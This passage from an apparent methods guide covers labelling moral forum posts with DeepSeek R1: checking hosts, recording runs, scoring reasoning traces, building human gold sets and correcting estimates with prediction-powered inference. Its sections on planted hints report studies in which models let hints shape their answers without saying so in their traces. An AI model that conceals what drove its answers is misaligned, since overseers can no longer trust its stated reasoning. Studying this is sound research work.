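DeepSeek's own service no longer offers R1, so anyone who wants the full R1 model without buying the hardware has to use another host. Some hosts make the versions clear. For example, Alibaba Cloud (2025) lists R1 and R1-0528 separately. It also offers V3.1 and V3.2 with reasoning off by default, so a researcher who switches from R1 to V3.2 there by changing only the model name could lose the reasoning trace.

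Two hosts that offer the same model under the same name may give different answers. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), an honest host may run the right weights with different software, batching or handling of settings. Other hosts can quantize the model without making this clear, or serve a different model but report the requested name. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights.

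Outsiders have trouble telling these cases apart. *API-TAIL* (2026), which tested 26 honest services for two open models, says the main obstacle is that there is no single standard way to serve a model. A check that is too strict will wrongly flag honest hosts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether 4-bit copies of small models could be detected from their text depended on the model and the test questions, and that copies of larger models were easier to detect.

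Open weights let a researcher keep an exact copy of the model, confirm with a checksum that the file is unchanged, and run it again years later with a known template and settings. The same weights may still produce different text on other hardware. A host may not be running those weights, and somebody else's quantized version may not behave like the original. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents quantized files in public collections that do not work at all.

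### A record sheet for a labelling run

A colleague can only repeat what the researcher wrote down. One sheet per run is enough, with "unknown" wherever a host won't disclose something.

| Record | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and version, such as R1-0528; for a local copy, the download source, revision and checksum |
| Number format | FP8, BF16 or other; for a quantized copy, the bits, the method and who made it |
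| Machine | GPU type and number, software and version, largest batch size |
| Host | Company, region, address of the service, start and end times of the run |
| Returned identifiers | The model name and any version code in each response |
| Full prompt | One complete example after the template has been applied, including any system prompt and date |
| Reasoning | On or off, effort level, and whether the template opens the trace |
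| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, repetition penalties and seeds |
| Limits and filters | Output limit, safety checks, web search |
| Labels | Draws per post, rule for combining them, version of the program that reads the answers |
| Raw output | Every response and trace, including failures and retries |

The raw output is the most useful entry because, if the program that reads the answers has a bug, the researcher can correct the labels without rerunning the model. For hosted models, the returned version code helps track changes. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI, for instance, provides a "system fingerprint" for this purpose but promises only "mostly consistent" answers even when the settings stay the same.

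### A short test for a new host

A researcher with a trusted local copy of the model can compare its answers with a host's on the same prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls this a model equality test. Statistical versions look for any difference in the output. A labeller can use a simpler version that compares only the labels, and it also works for comparing two hosts. It follows the audit of swapped details, but the labeller changes the host instead of the posts.

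1. Pick 300 posts from the pilot, at least a third of them contested.
2. Label them twice with the old setup to get the normal sampling spread, using the same temperature and number of draws as in the real run.
3. Label them once on the new host with the same prompt and settings.
4. Count the labels that differ from the first old run, separately for each direction.

At zero temperature, the two runs on the old host could agree perfectly, which would make every harmless rounding difference on the new host look like a fault. The variation between runs also has to be measured on the model in question, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that DeepSeek-V3's repeated verdicts varied much more than GPT-4.1's.

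The results for two hosts might look like this:

| Compared with the first old run | Labels that differ | "Acceptable" to "wrong" | "Wrong" to "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second old run | 24 (8%) | 13 | 11 |
| Host A | 27 (9%) | 14 | 13 |
| Host B | 51 (17%) | 38 | 13 |

Host A's labels differ from the old setup's about as much as repeated runs of the old setup differ from each other, so the researcher can use Host A. Host B changes twice as many labels and raises the "wrong" rate by (38 − 13) ÷ 300, or about 8 percentage points. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. With 300 posts, the test will usually miss a small increase, such as from 8% to 11%, so a study that depends on small differences needs a larger set.

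The responses often point to the cause. Missing traces suggest a problem with the template or the reasoning setting, and traces that stop mid-sentence suggest a lower output limit. If the traces are present and complete, the host may be running a quantized copy of the model or a different model. Unless the researcher can find and fix the difference, it is safest to label the whole collection on one host.

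One test at the start doesn't cover a long run, because a host can later change the model or send some requests to a cheaper one. Mixing a few dozen of the 300 test posts into each day's requests would catch a large change while the run is still going. A host that treats suspected audits differently would also have trouble recognising this one, because the test posts are ordinary forum posts.

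## Judging the reasoning behind a verdict

A model can give the same label when the prompt is reworded, sampled again or run on a different host, and still justify that label with a bad argument. R1 usually writes out its argument, so a researcher can check it. It helps to decide before reading whether to check that the reasoning is good, that it supports the verdict, or that it produced the verdict.

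R1's reasoning can be good without supporting its verdict. In its trace on the dog-walker, R1 might weigh the rain, the money and the silence sensibly, conclude that keeping the full fee was wrong, and then answer "acceptable". The reasoning can also support the verdict without having produced it. R1 might argue well for "acceptable" when it would have given that answer whatever it wrote, for instance because the prompt listed that option first.

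### Scoring a trace against written criteria

*MoReBench* tests the quality of moral reasoning with 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria. In about 59% of the scenarios, the model advises a person, and in the rest an AI system has to act by itself. For each scenario, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria and gave each a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the list. The criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, proceeds clearly, explains how the considerations relate to one another, helps somebody act, and avoids harmful advice.

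A much shorter list for the dog-walker might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the trace meet it? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the rain and the dog's refusal were good reasons to go back | +2 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Recognises that the neighbour paid for time the dog didn't get | +3 | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Considers that the neighbour would want to know | +3 | No | 0 of 3 |
| Suggests a remedy, such as returning part of the fee | +1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
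| Recommends making up an excuse | −3 | No | 3 of 3 |

A trace earns the points for a negative criterion by not meeting it, so this one gets 9 of 12 points, or 75 out of 100. (The formula printed in the paper would run from −1 to 1. The example follows the paper's description, which puts the worst possible score at 0 and the best at 100.)

The researchers used a language model, gpt-oss-120B, to check whether a trace meets each criterion. Measured against human experts, it had an F1 of 76%, while GPT-5 had 77% but cost about 80 times as much. Errors at that rate make a single trace's score unreliable, but they matter less in an average over the researchers' 500 scenarios.

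The table shows the percentage of criteria that each open model's traces satisfied.

| Model | Identifies considerations | Clear | Logical | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.9 | 52.6 | 43.4 | 49.1 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 63.1 | 84.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.9 | 56.5 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 74.5 |
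| gpt-oss-120B | 48.8 | 47.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 72.0 |

R1-0528 outscored the newer V3.1 on every dimension, including by 14 points on logic, which here means explaining how conflicting considerations trade off. Logic was the weakest dimension across all 14 models in the study, averaging 47.9%. The closed models' scores are hard to compare with the open models' because companies such as OpenAI generally release only summaries of the reasoning traces, which may leave out considerations in the full trace.

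The smaller gpt-oss model beat the larger one on all five dimensions, and the two Qwen models scored about the same. The researchers suggest that large models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, while small ones write longer traces that contain more to credit. They therefore also report a corrected score, which multiplies each model's score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of its traces in characters. A model that scores 60 with traces averaging 3,000 characters then gets 20. After this correction, the larger gpt-oss and Qwen models score higher than the smaller ones. The correction is crude, though, since it halves the score of a model that writes twice as much, even if everything it adds is relevant. For a labeller, the uncorrected score is a fair measure of how much a reviewer will find in the trace, but a poor guide to how well the model judges.

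### Why mathematics scores don't predict these results

The correlations between *MoReBench* scores and scores on four popular benchmarks, including one for mathematics and one for programming, were between −0.25 and 0.22. A mathematics benchmark gives full marks for a correct final answer, however the model reached it. *MoReBench* scores what the trace covers and how it connects the points, not the conclusion itself. DeepSeek trained R1 by rewarding correct final answers, so that stage of training did not reward it for mentioning everyone a decision affects.

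With only 14 models, a correlation near 0.2 is compatible with anything from a weak negative relation to a fairly strong positive one, and the closed models' summaries add noise, so the result doesn't prove that mathematical and moral reasoning are unrelated. But it means that a high AIME score is no reason to expect good moral reasoning from a distilled model. *MoReBench* includes none of DeepSeek's distilled models.

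The researchers also checked whether the criteria favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 cases, experts wrote good analyses of about 500 words, and other experts wrote equally good ones for the opposite conclusion. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These scores also offer a rough version of the human comparison that Lazar and Zhu found missing. If they are on the same scale as the models' scores, the best models scored higher than the experts, but the models could write much more than 500 words.

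### An audit that ranked R1 last

R1 did much worse in *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models on six new dilemmas, written so that the models couldn't rely on published discussions. GPT-4o rated each model's output from 0 to 100 on analytic quality, breadth of ethical considerations, depth of explanation, consistency and decisiveness. R1 averaged 73.0 and came last, behind the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B at 77.0. GPT-4o gave itself the top score, 88.8.

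R1 picked the most common option in five of the six dilemmas, so its low rating must reflect how it explained its choices. GPT-4o described R1's responses as less structured and sometimes inconsistent.

On a different set of prompts, however, R1 scored 93.2 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.8. A rating that moves by 20 points when the prompts change is weak evidence about R1 in general. Neuman and colleagues warn that the ratings partly depend on how much detail a model gives, and that a terse model may lose points for its style. R1 wrote 1,800 words on the new dilemmas, the fewest of the six models with a reported count. Length can't fully explain the ratings, because Mistral 7B wrote the most and still came second to last, and adjusting for word counts left the rankings much the same.

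*MoReBench* is the better guide to a model's reasoning because its judge answers a narrow question about each criterion, and humans have checked those answers. A rating of 70 for "analytic quality" gives a reader nothing specific to check. The two tests used different versions of R1 and different material, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

### Reasonable disagreement and clear answers

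Both tests score the reasoning partly because their designers doubt that most dilemmas have one right answer. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, makes the fullest case for this approach. Of the 69 papers it surveys on the moral competence of language models, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, while only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable.

Their argument starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. To turn those disagreements into an answer key, somebody has to combine the judgments, and different methods of combining them give different keys. The combined judgments can even contradict one another. Suppose the dog-walker's conduct was wrong only if the neighbour was owed a full hour and silence about a short walk is deceptive:

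| | Owed a full hour? | Silence deceptive? | Conduct wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dog owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second dog owner | Yes | No | No |
| Third dog owner | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each owner is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The label in the key would therefore be "not wrong" if the owners voted on the verdict and "wrong" if they voted on the premises.

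Snoswell and colleagues propose judging a model by the standard of reasonableness that people in a plural society apply to each other. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes.

Some cases do have clear answers. If the writer had locked the dog outside in the storm for fun, "acceptable" would be the wrong verdict, however good the reasoning behind it. Snoswell and colleagues allow for this, since they reject a single right answer only "in general, outside of extreme cases". Their first condition also needs such cases, because a range of acceptable verdicts must exclude something. The disagreement is therefore about how many posts are clear, and a labeller can score the verdict on the clear posts and the reasoning on the contested ones. It is best to sort the posts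 before running the model, so that nobody can excuse a wrong verdict by calling the post contested afterwards.

The argument applies only to labels presented as defensible. A label for the majority opinion of dog owners needs one correct value, and whether that value comes from the owners' views on the premises or on the verdict depends on what the survey asked.

### Justifications that don't match the choice

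A model can give good reasons and then choose an action those reasons don't support. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for this mismatch in more than 600 responses from 13 models, including R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models responded to six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a broken promise. Language models then classified each justification by Kohlberg's stages of moral development, the theory behind the Defining Issues Test.

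Stages 5 and 6, which appeal to social contracts and universal principles, accounted for 86% of the responses. The figure for people is about 20%, according to the paper, with half of people at stage 4, which appeals to law and social order. Some models paired a stage 5 or 6 justification with a choice that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. Kasat and colleagues call this moral decoupling. It was strongest in gpt-oss-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and weakest in R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

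That is mildly good news for R1, but the method has a serious weakness. As with the Defining Issues Test, people who reason at the same stage can make opposite choices. A choice therefore probably doesn't have a stage, and a mismatch between the stage of the reasons and the stage of the choice isn't necessarily a contradiction.

Kohlberg's theory also describes how people develop from childhood into adulthood, so it may not apply to a language model, which learned from books that contain a great deal of stage 6 language. Kasat and colleagues accept part of this objection and describe the stages as a framework for comparison, not a claim about how models develop. They attribute their results to alignment training, which they say teaches models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without its substance. The data don't establish this, because the type of training had no statistically significant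 effect of its own on the stages (p = 0.065).

Reviewers still have reason to distrust the models' moral rhetoric. In this study, every model's justifications averaged stage 5 or higher, but when Marjanović and colleagues had R1 rank ready-made considerations in the Defining Issues Test, it gave only 35% of its points in English to principled ones. R1 can evidently write about universal principles without prioritizing them when it has to choose, so a reviewer shouldn't give a trace extra credit for mentioning human dignity.

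A simpler way to test whether the reasoning supports the verdict, which requires no theory of development, is for a reader to cover the final answer, predict it from the reasoning, and compare the two. The meaning of a mismatch depends on whether the answer or the reasoning comes first. Elkins and Chun asked for the decision before the reasons, so a mismatch means that the model failed to defend a decision it had already given. R1 writes its trace first, so if its final answer contradicts the trace, the model has departed from its own earlier reasoning.

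### Changing frameworks partway through

R1 might condemn the dog-walker's silence as a breach of duty in one paragraph and add up the harm in the next. Such switching is common and not obviously a fault, though it can look as if the model is searching for an argument. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason in four set steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks, such as Kantian duty and utilitarianism. The leading framework changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and only about one response in six kept the same one throughout.

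Those rates partly reflect the method. The leading framework in a step most often got only about 35 of the 100 points, compared with 20 each in an even split, so a fairly small shift could change the leader. The prompt also told the models to consider several perspectives in the third step. The rates come from short answers in a fixed format, not from R1's long traces.

A separate experiment with six OpenAI models suggests that forcing a model to keep to one framework makes its answers worse. With the four steps and a free choice of frameworks, the models matched the reference answers on 60.8% of scenarios. When the researchers restricted them to one framework, the figure fell to 53.4%. A reviewer should therefore mark a change of framework as a fault only when the conclusion depends on it and the model gives no reason for it. Researchers cannot yet rely on automatic checks alone to judge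 this. Although Huang and colleagues used them for different purposes, their scoring model and human annotators gave very different results. The model classed most of the changes as lacking an explicit justification, while the annotators considered the changes justified in 94% of their judgments.

### Reasons before and after the decision

A model's argument may be good and fit the verdict, yet have had no part in producing it. None of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues tested whether a model's justifications were the basis for its verdicts. Other studies have approached the question by changing when the model gives its reasons, or by planting a cause for the verdict that the model should mention in its reasons.

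In the trolley study by Samway and colleagues, the order of reasons and decision affected the reasons as well as the choices:

| | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of consequentialist over deontological reasons (CDGap) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Share of the possible extra lives saved (utility) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

When the models decided first and explained afterwards, they appealed to consequences more but saved fewer people. Both can be true because the study's list of consequentialist reasons includes a person's future contribution and remaining years of life, as well as the number of people saved. A model that has already saved one doctor over five criminals can defend its choice on either of the first two grounds, but not on the third.

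Writing reasons first therefore has an effect, but the experiment doesn't show that the particular reasons a model wrote caused it. Samway and colleagues also found that the reasons models gave correlated with how often the models saved the larger group, and more strongly when the reasons came first. But they say this correlation, which is between models, can't establish a cause. Samway and colleagues asked reasoning models such as R1 only for a decision, so the comparison of the two orders is at best indirect evidence about R1's traces.

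### Planted hints

A hint test adds a hint towards one answer to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model then changes its answer to C, the hint probably influenced it, and an accurate reasoning trace should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier tests in which R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of such cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25%.

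Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. The six kinds of hint included an authority's opinion, a visual pattern and a clue hidden in metadata. A second paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), sorts 10,506 cases in which these models gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. The figure for "both" can be calculated from the other three.

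| Where the response mentions the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Both trace and final answer | 32.3% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The traces mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with 39% for R1 in the earlier tests, though the models and questions may differ. The 88% includes any trace with words related to the hint, and a model can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on honesty than to a measurement of it.

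The difference between the trace and the final answer is the more useful result for labelling, because someone who saves only R1's short final explanation will probably miss many influences that appear in the trace. Where the models mentioned a hint also varied with the type of hint. When they followed a professor's opinion, 58.8% of the responses mentioned it in both the trace and the final answer, but some other kinds of hints mostly appeared in the trace alone.

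All of these questions had an answer key, and none of the hint tests used moral posts. A researcher can run a small hint test on the posts to be labelled. Suppose R1 labels 200 posts twice without a hint, and 16 labels differ between the runs. In a third run, each prompt says that an ethics professor disagrees with R1's first label, and 50 labels differ from the first run. Since about 16 labels would probably have changed without the hint, the hint probably caused about 34 of the changes. If 20 of the 50 traces mention the professor as a reason, that is 40% of all the changes, but it could be as much as 59% (20 ÷ 34) of those the hint caused.

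A researcher who has downloaded the weights can also edit a trace and have the model write a new final answer from it. Suppose a trace relies on the fifty minutes that the neighbour paid for and didn't get. If the model answers "wrong" in 18 of 20 draws with that passage and in 6 of 20 without it, the passage clearly affects the verdict. If the count only falls to 17, the verdict doesn't depend on the passage, unless the trace repeats the point elsewhere. This test can show how the trace affects the answer, but not why the model wrote that trace. The order of the options, for example, may have influenced the argument from its first line.

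### One trace, step by step

The following trace on the dog-walker's post is invented, and much shorter than a real one.

> 1. The neighbour paid for an hour, and the dog got ten minutes.
> 2. The dog wouldn't leave the porch, and dragging it through the rain would have been unkind, so going back inside was reasonable.
> 3. The neighbour had said that short walks were fine in bad weather.
> 4. Since going back inside was reasonable, keeping the full fee was reasonable too.
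> 5. But wait, she paid for fifty minutes she didn't get. He should have returned some of the money, so keeping all of it was wrong.
>
> Final answer: It was acceptable.

| Check | Fault | How a reviewer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts added | The post doesn't mention the permission in step 3, or that the writer is a man | Look for each factual claim in the post |
| Considerations missed | The writer said nothing, and the neighbour would probably have wanted to know | Compare the trace with a list written before reading it |
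| Steps that don't follow | Step 4 moves from the short walk to the money without a reason | Ask whether someone could accept the premise and reject the conclusion |
| Answer contradicts the trace | Step 5 concludes "wrong", and the final answer is "acceptable" | Cover the final answer and predict it |

This trace would score 75 on the short list of criteria above. It mentions the rain, the money and a remedy, and it doesn't recommend an excuse. Criteria that only cover what a trace mentions won't catch an invented fact or a contradictory answer, so a reviewer has to check for those separately.

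The faults differ in importance. The permission in step 3 could decide the case if it were real, so the reviewer should ask whether the argument still works without it. The word "he" makes no difference here, but it would matter in an audit of how the model treats men and women. Step 4 is a bad inference that step 5 corrects. R1 often tries a line of argument and drops it, and a dropped step is a fault only if the final answer still relies on it. The final answer here seems to rely on step 4, because the only other support for "acceptable" in the trace is the invented permission.

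Missed considerations are the hardest fault to see because they don't appear in the trace. They may also be common in real posts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with nearly 600 people, who compared moral analyses by language models and by lay people. In the first, which used tidy published cases, the judges thought DeepSeek-V3 was better than the lay writers at picking out what mattered morally. They thought it was worse in the second, which used 12 new cases that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

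Both differences were small, with the estimates implying that V3 would win about 54% of such comparisons on the tidy cases and 47% on the cluttered ones. Kilov and colleagues had also picked the best human answer for each case, so these figures don't compare V3 with a typical person. The test didn't include R1. But forum posts resemble the cluttered cases more than the tidy ones, so a reviewer should list the considerations in the post before reading the trace, which could influence what they include.

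### Using traces to review labels

A trace is most useful for finding mistakes that a reader can confirm without knowing how the model works. If R1 writes that the neighbour gave permission, a reader can check that claim against the post. If R1 applies the forum's deception rule to silence in many traces, the wording of the rule probably needs to change. A trace that ends in "wrong" beside a label of "acceptable" could reveal a fault in the program that extracts the answer, so the reviewer should look at the raw response before attributing the mismatch to the model.

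When the final answer really contradicts the trace, it is better to flag the post, draw more answers and send the post to a person if the contradiction recurs. Replacing the label with the trace's conclusion would mean labelling some posts by a different method from the rest.

How much a bad trace counts against a label depends on the target:

| Target | What a bad trace means for the label |
|---|---|
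| What dog owners think | Little by itself, because the survey decides whether the label is right |
| Whether the post breaks a written rule | The label needs checking if the trace misquotes the rule or adds a fact that the rule depends on |
| A morally defensible answer | The label lacks its support, even if a better argument could defend the same verdict |

Reviewers should be more cautious with a good trace than with a bad one. An invented fact is an error whether or not it affected the verdict, but a convincing argument may have had little to do with how R1 reached its verdict. DeepSeek warns that R1's first-person style can draw unwarranted trust. Reviewers should therefore judge the post before reading the trace, then record that judgment and any later change. If they often switch to the model's verdict, comparing them with a second group that never sees the traces can show how much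 of the agreement comes from R1's persuasiveness.

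## Checking the labels against human annotators

A reviewer can find bad arguments in R1's traces, but even a faultless trace doesn't prove that the label is right. To find out how often the labels are wrong, a researcher needs people to label some of the same posts. If the labels are meant to show what dog owners think, the researcher surveys a sample of dog owners about those posts. If the target is a written rule or a defensible answer, the researcher uses trained annotators, whose labels serve as the gold labels.

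### Building the gold set

Suppose R1 has labelled posts from an advice forum as "wrong" or "acceptable", and the researcher can afford gold labels for 400 of them.

The annotators need a codebook, a document that defines each label and settles the predictable borderline cases. For the dog-walker, it has to include a rule for conduct that was fine in one part but not in another. The annotators should practise on posts outside the gold set, which will expose gaps in the codebook, and then the researcher should stop changing it. Elkins and Chun did this when they had people check part of their study of "should" and "should not", and they discarded 51 responses that their coders had labelled while the codebook was still changing.

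The 400 posts must be a random sample of the collection to show how often R1 errs overall. The sample will contain few of the hardest posts, so it's worth adding perhaps 100 contested ones and reporting their results separately. At least two annotators should label every post independently, without seeing R1's label or trace.

The next step is to compare the annotators with each other. Suppose each marks 26% of the posts "wrong" and they agree on 352 of the 400, or 88%. Some of that agreement would occur even if they labelled at random at those rates. Both would say "wrong" on 0.26 × 0.26 = 6.8% of posts and "acceptable" on 0.74 × 0.74 = 54.8%, a total of 61.5% after rounding. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

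kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.615) ÷ (1 − 0.615) = 0.69

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels. A low value can mean that the codebook is vague or that the posts are contested, and reading the posts that annotators disagreed on usually shows which.

The choice of agreement measure can matter when one label dominates. In Elkins and Chun's study, the two coders agreed on the stance of 82% of 198 responses. Kappa and alpha were both 0.70, but Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.79. Elkins and Chun prefer AC1 because more than half the responses fell into one class. Publishing the full table of counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

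Someone then has to settle the disagreements, ideally a third person who gives written reasons. Dropping the disputed posts would leave only the easy ones and make R1 look better. The original labels are worth keeping because they show where the annotators disagreed.

### Accuracy and kappa

Suppose the comparison between R1 and the settled gold labels looks like this:

| | Gold: wrong | Gold: acceptable | Total |
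|---|---|---|---|
| R1: wrong | 88 | 40 | 128 |
| R1: acceptable | 16 | 256 | 272 |
| Total | 104 | 296 | 400 |

R1 wrongly flags 40 posts (10% of the sample) and misses 16 (4%). Its accuracy is 344 ÷ 400 = 0.86, but a program that labelled every post "acceptable" would score 0.74. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so that program would get a kappa of 0. R1 labels 32% of the posts "wrong" and the annotators label 26% "wrong", so chance agreement is 0.32 × 0.26 + 0.68 × 0.74 = 0.586, and R1's kappa is (0.86 − 0.586) ÷ (1 − 0.586), or about 0.66.

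R1's kappa of 0.66 with the settled labels is close to the annotators' 0.69 with each other, partly because the settled labels contain fewer mistakes than either annotator's own and so are easier to agree with. It is fairer to compare R1 with each annotator separately.

Neither accuracy nor kappa shows whether R1 flags too many posts or too few. If R1 had wrongly flagged 28 posts and missed 28, its accuracy would still be 0.86 and its kappa would fall slightly, to 0.64, but the share of posts it labelled as wrongdoing would be exactly right. A study that reports only that share would be better off with those labels than with R1's actual ones.

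The researcher should also read the 56 posts on which R1 and the gold labels differ, because some gold labels will be mistaken. Chen and colleagues give an example from their tests of moral labelling. Human annotators labelled the sentence "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships" as not involving liberty, while the model labelled it as involving liberty. The model's label seems right. But if the researcher corrects gold labels only where R1 disagrees, every correction will raise R1's score. A fairer check would include posts on which the two labels agree and hide which label came from R1.

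### A human check and a judge that never abstained

Elkins and Chun's human check shows that a simple scoring program can mistake other responses for endorsement. Their program recorded any disagreement with a "should not" proposal as endorsement of the act. The human coders read each response and chose among five classes: it supports the act, opposes it, finds it permissible but not required, is uncertain, or refuses to answer.

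Of the 102 endorsements the program counted in the sample, the coders confirmed 63 and rejected 39 (38%). In 25 of those 39, the response opposed the act. For example, one response disagreed with "he should not rob the store" but then explained why robbing the store would be wrong.

The 38% figure describes this sample, not all 27,000 responses, because Elkins and Chun included extra responses to negative wordings. All nine counted endorsements were genuine under the plain "should" wording, but 26 of 57 were not under wordings like "should not save his daughter if he must rob the store". The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of wordings, so the random sample and the hard cases need separate results.

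The program's errors also varied by model. Its kappa with the coders was 0.90 for the four Chinese models, which included DeepSeek-V3.2 but not R1, 0.74 for the US commercial models, and only 0.25 for the small open models. The overall kappa of 0.60 doesn't show that the program was nearly useless for the small open models.

Elkins and Chun then tested whether GPT-4o-mini could replace the coders. Its accuracy was 0.81, but its macro-F1 was 0.35, well below the 0.70 they had required in advance. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a class with 11 responses counts as much as one with 110.

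| Class | Responses in the gold set | GPT-4o-mini's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes the act | 110 | 0.88 |
| Supports the act | 64 | 0.88 |
| Uncertain, or depends on the facts | 12 | 0 |
| Refuses or gives no valid answer | 11 | 0 |
| Permissible but not required | 1 | 0 |

The two high scores alone add up to five times the reported average of 0.35, so the other three scores must be zero. GPT-4o-mini never chose the uncertain or refusal class, so it assigned a stance to models that had declined to take one. This barely lowers accuracy because those classes are rare. GPT-5-mini, a newer model, used only two of the five classes.

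Macro-F1 is a harsh measure here because a fifth of the score depends on a single response. But without that response's class, the average would still be only 0.44. The same problem could arise in a labelling run with the option "It depends on a fact that the post doesn't give". If R1 never picks it and the annotators pick it for 6% of posts, accuracy falls by at most six points, while the highest possible macro-F1 falls by a third.

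### Correcting the total

Back in the two-label example, suppose R1 also labels 10,000 further posts and calls 30% of them wrong. The gold set shows that R1 flags too many, so the researcher should subtract the excess:

corrected rate = 30% − (32% − 26%) = 24%

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. The method also gives a confidence interval. Score each gold post +1 if R1 wrongly flagged it, −1 if R1 missed it and 0 if R1 was right. The average score is 0.06 and the variance is 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.136. R1's labels on the other posts have a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The 95% interval extends either way by:

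1.96 × √(0.136 ÷ 400 + 0.21 ÷ 10,000) = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points

| Method | Estimated share of "wrong" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| R1's labels alone | 30% | ± 0.9 points |
| Gold labels alone | 26% | ± 4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 24% | ± 3.7 points |
| The same, with a weight of 0.6 on R1's labels | 24.8% | ± 3.2 points |

R1's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but it covers only sampling error and leaves out R1's tendency to flag too many posts. The corrected estimate is lower than the gold estimate because R1 flagged 32% of the gold posts and only 30% of the rest. This suggests that the gold sample happened to contain slightly more wrongdoing than the whole collection. Without R1's 10,000 labels, the annotators would have had to label about 530 posts to get an interval of 3.7 points, about 130 more than they did.

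The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which weights the machine labels by how useful they are. A weight of 0 ignores them, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The refinement matters most when the model is poor. If R1 wrongly flagged 10% of posts and missed another 10%, the original method would give an interval of ± 4.5 points, wider than the interval from the gold labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased.

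Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the gold posts and the others come from the same distribution, although they also describe extensions for certain kinds of shift. Without such an extension, a gold set from January can't correct labels for posts from August if the forum changed in between. The labelling setup must also be independent of the gold posts. If the researcher rewrites the prompt until R1 does well on those 400 posts, its error rate on them will understate its error rate on the rest, so prompt development needs a separate set of labelled posts.

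The method corrects the total but not the individual labels, so a moderator who removes every flagged post would still remove many acceptable ones.

### When errors distort a comparison

Researchers often want to compare groups. Suppose half of the 400 gold posts come from writers under 30, and the annotators call 26% of the posts in each half wrong. R1 makes the same 56 errors as before, but 30 of its 40 false flags fall on younger writers:

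| | Younger writers | Older writers |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 200 | 200 |
| Gold: wrong | 52 (26%) | 52 (26%) |
| Wrongly flagged | 30 | 10 |
| Missed | 8 | 8 |
| R1: wrong | 74 (37%) | 54 (27%) |

R1's labels show a ten-point difference between younger and older writers that the annotators didn't find, even though its overall accuracy is 0.86. More machine labels would only make this false difference look more certain. Changing the writer's age in a post would reveal the problem only if R1 reacts to the age itself rather than to something else, such as slang. The researcher can correct each group separately, subtracting 11 points for younger writers and 1 for older ones, but each correction is based on only 200 gold posts.

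In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a similar problem in a drug trial. They generated 10,000 patient records in which the drug raised the risk of a side effect by a known amount, then had three artificial annotators label the records.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly misses side effects in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
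| Mostly misses side effects in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

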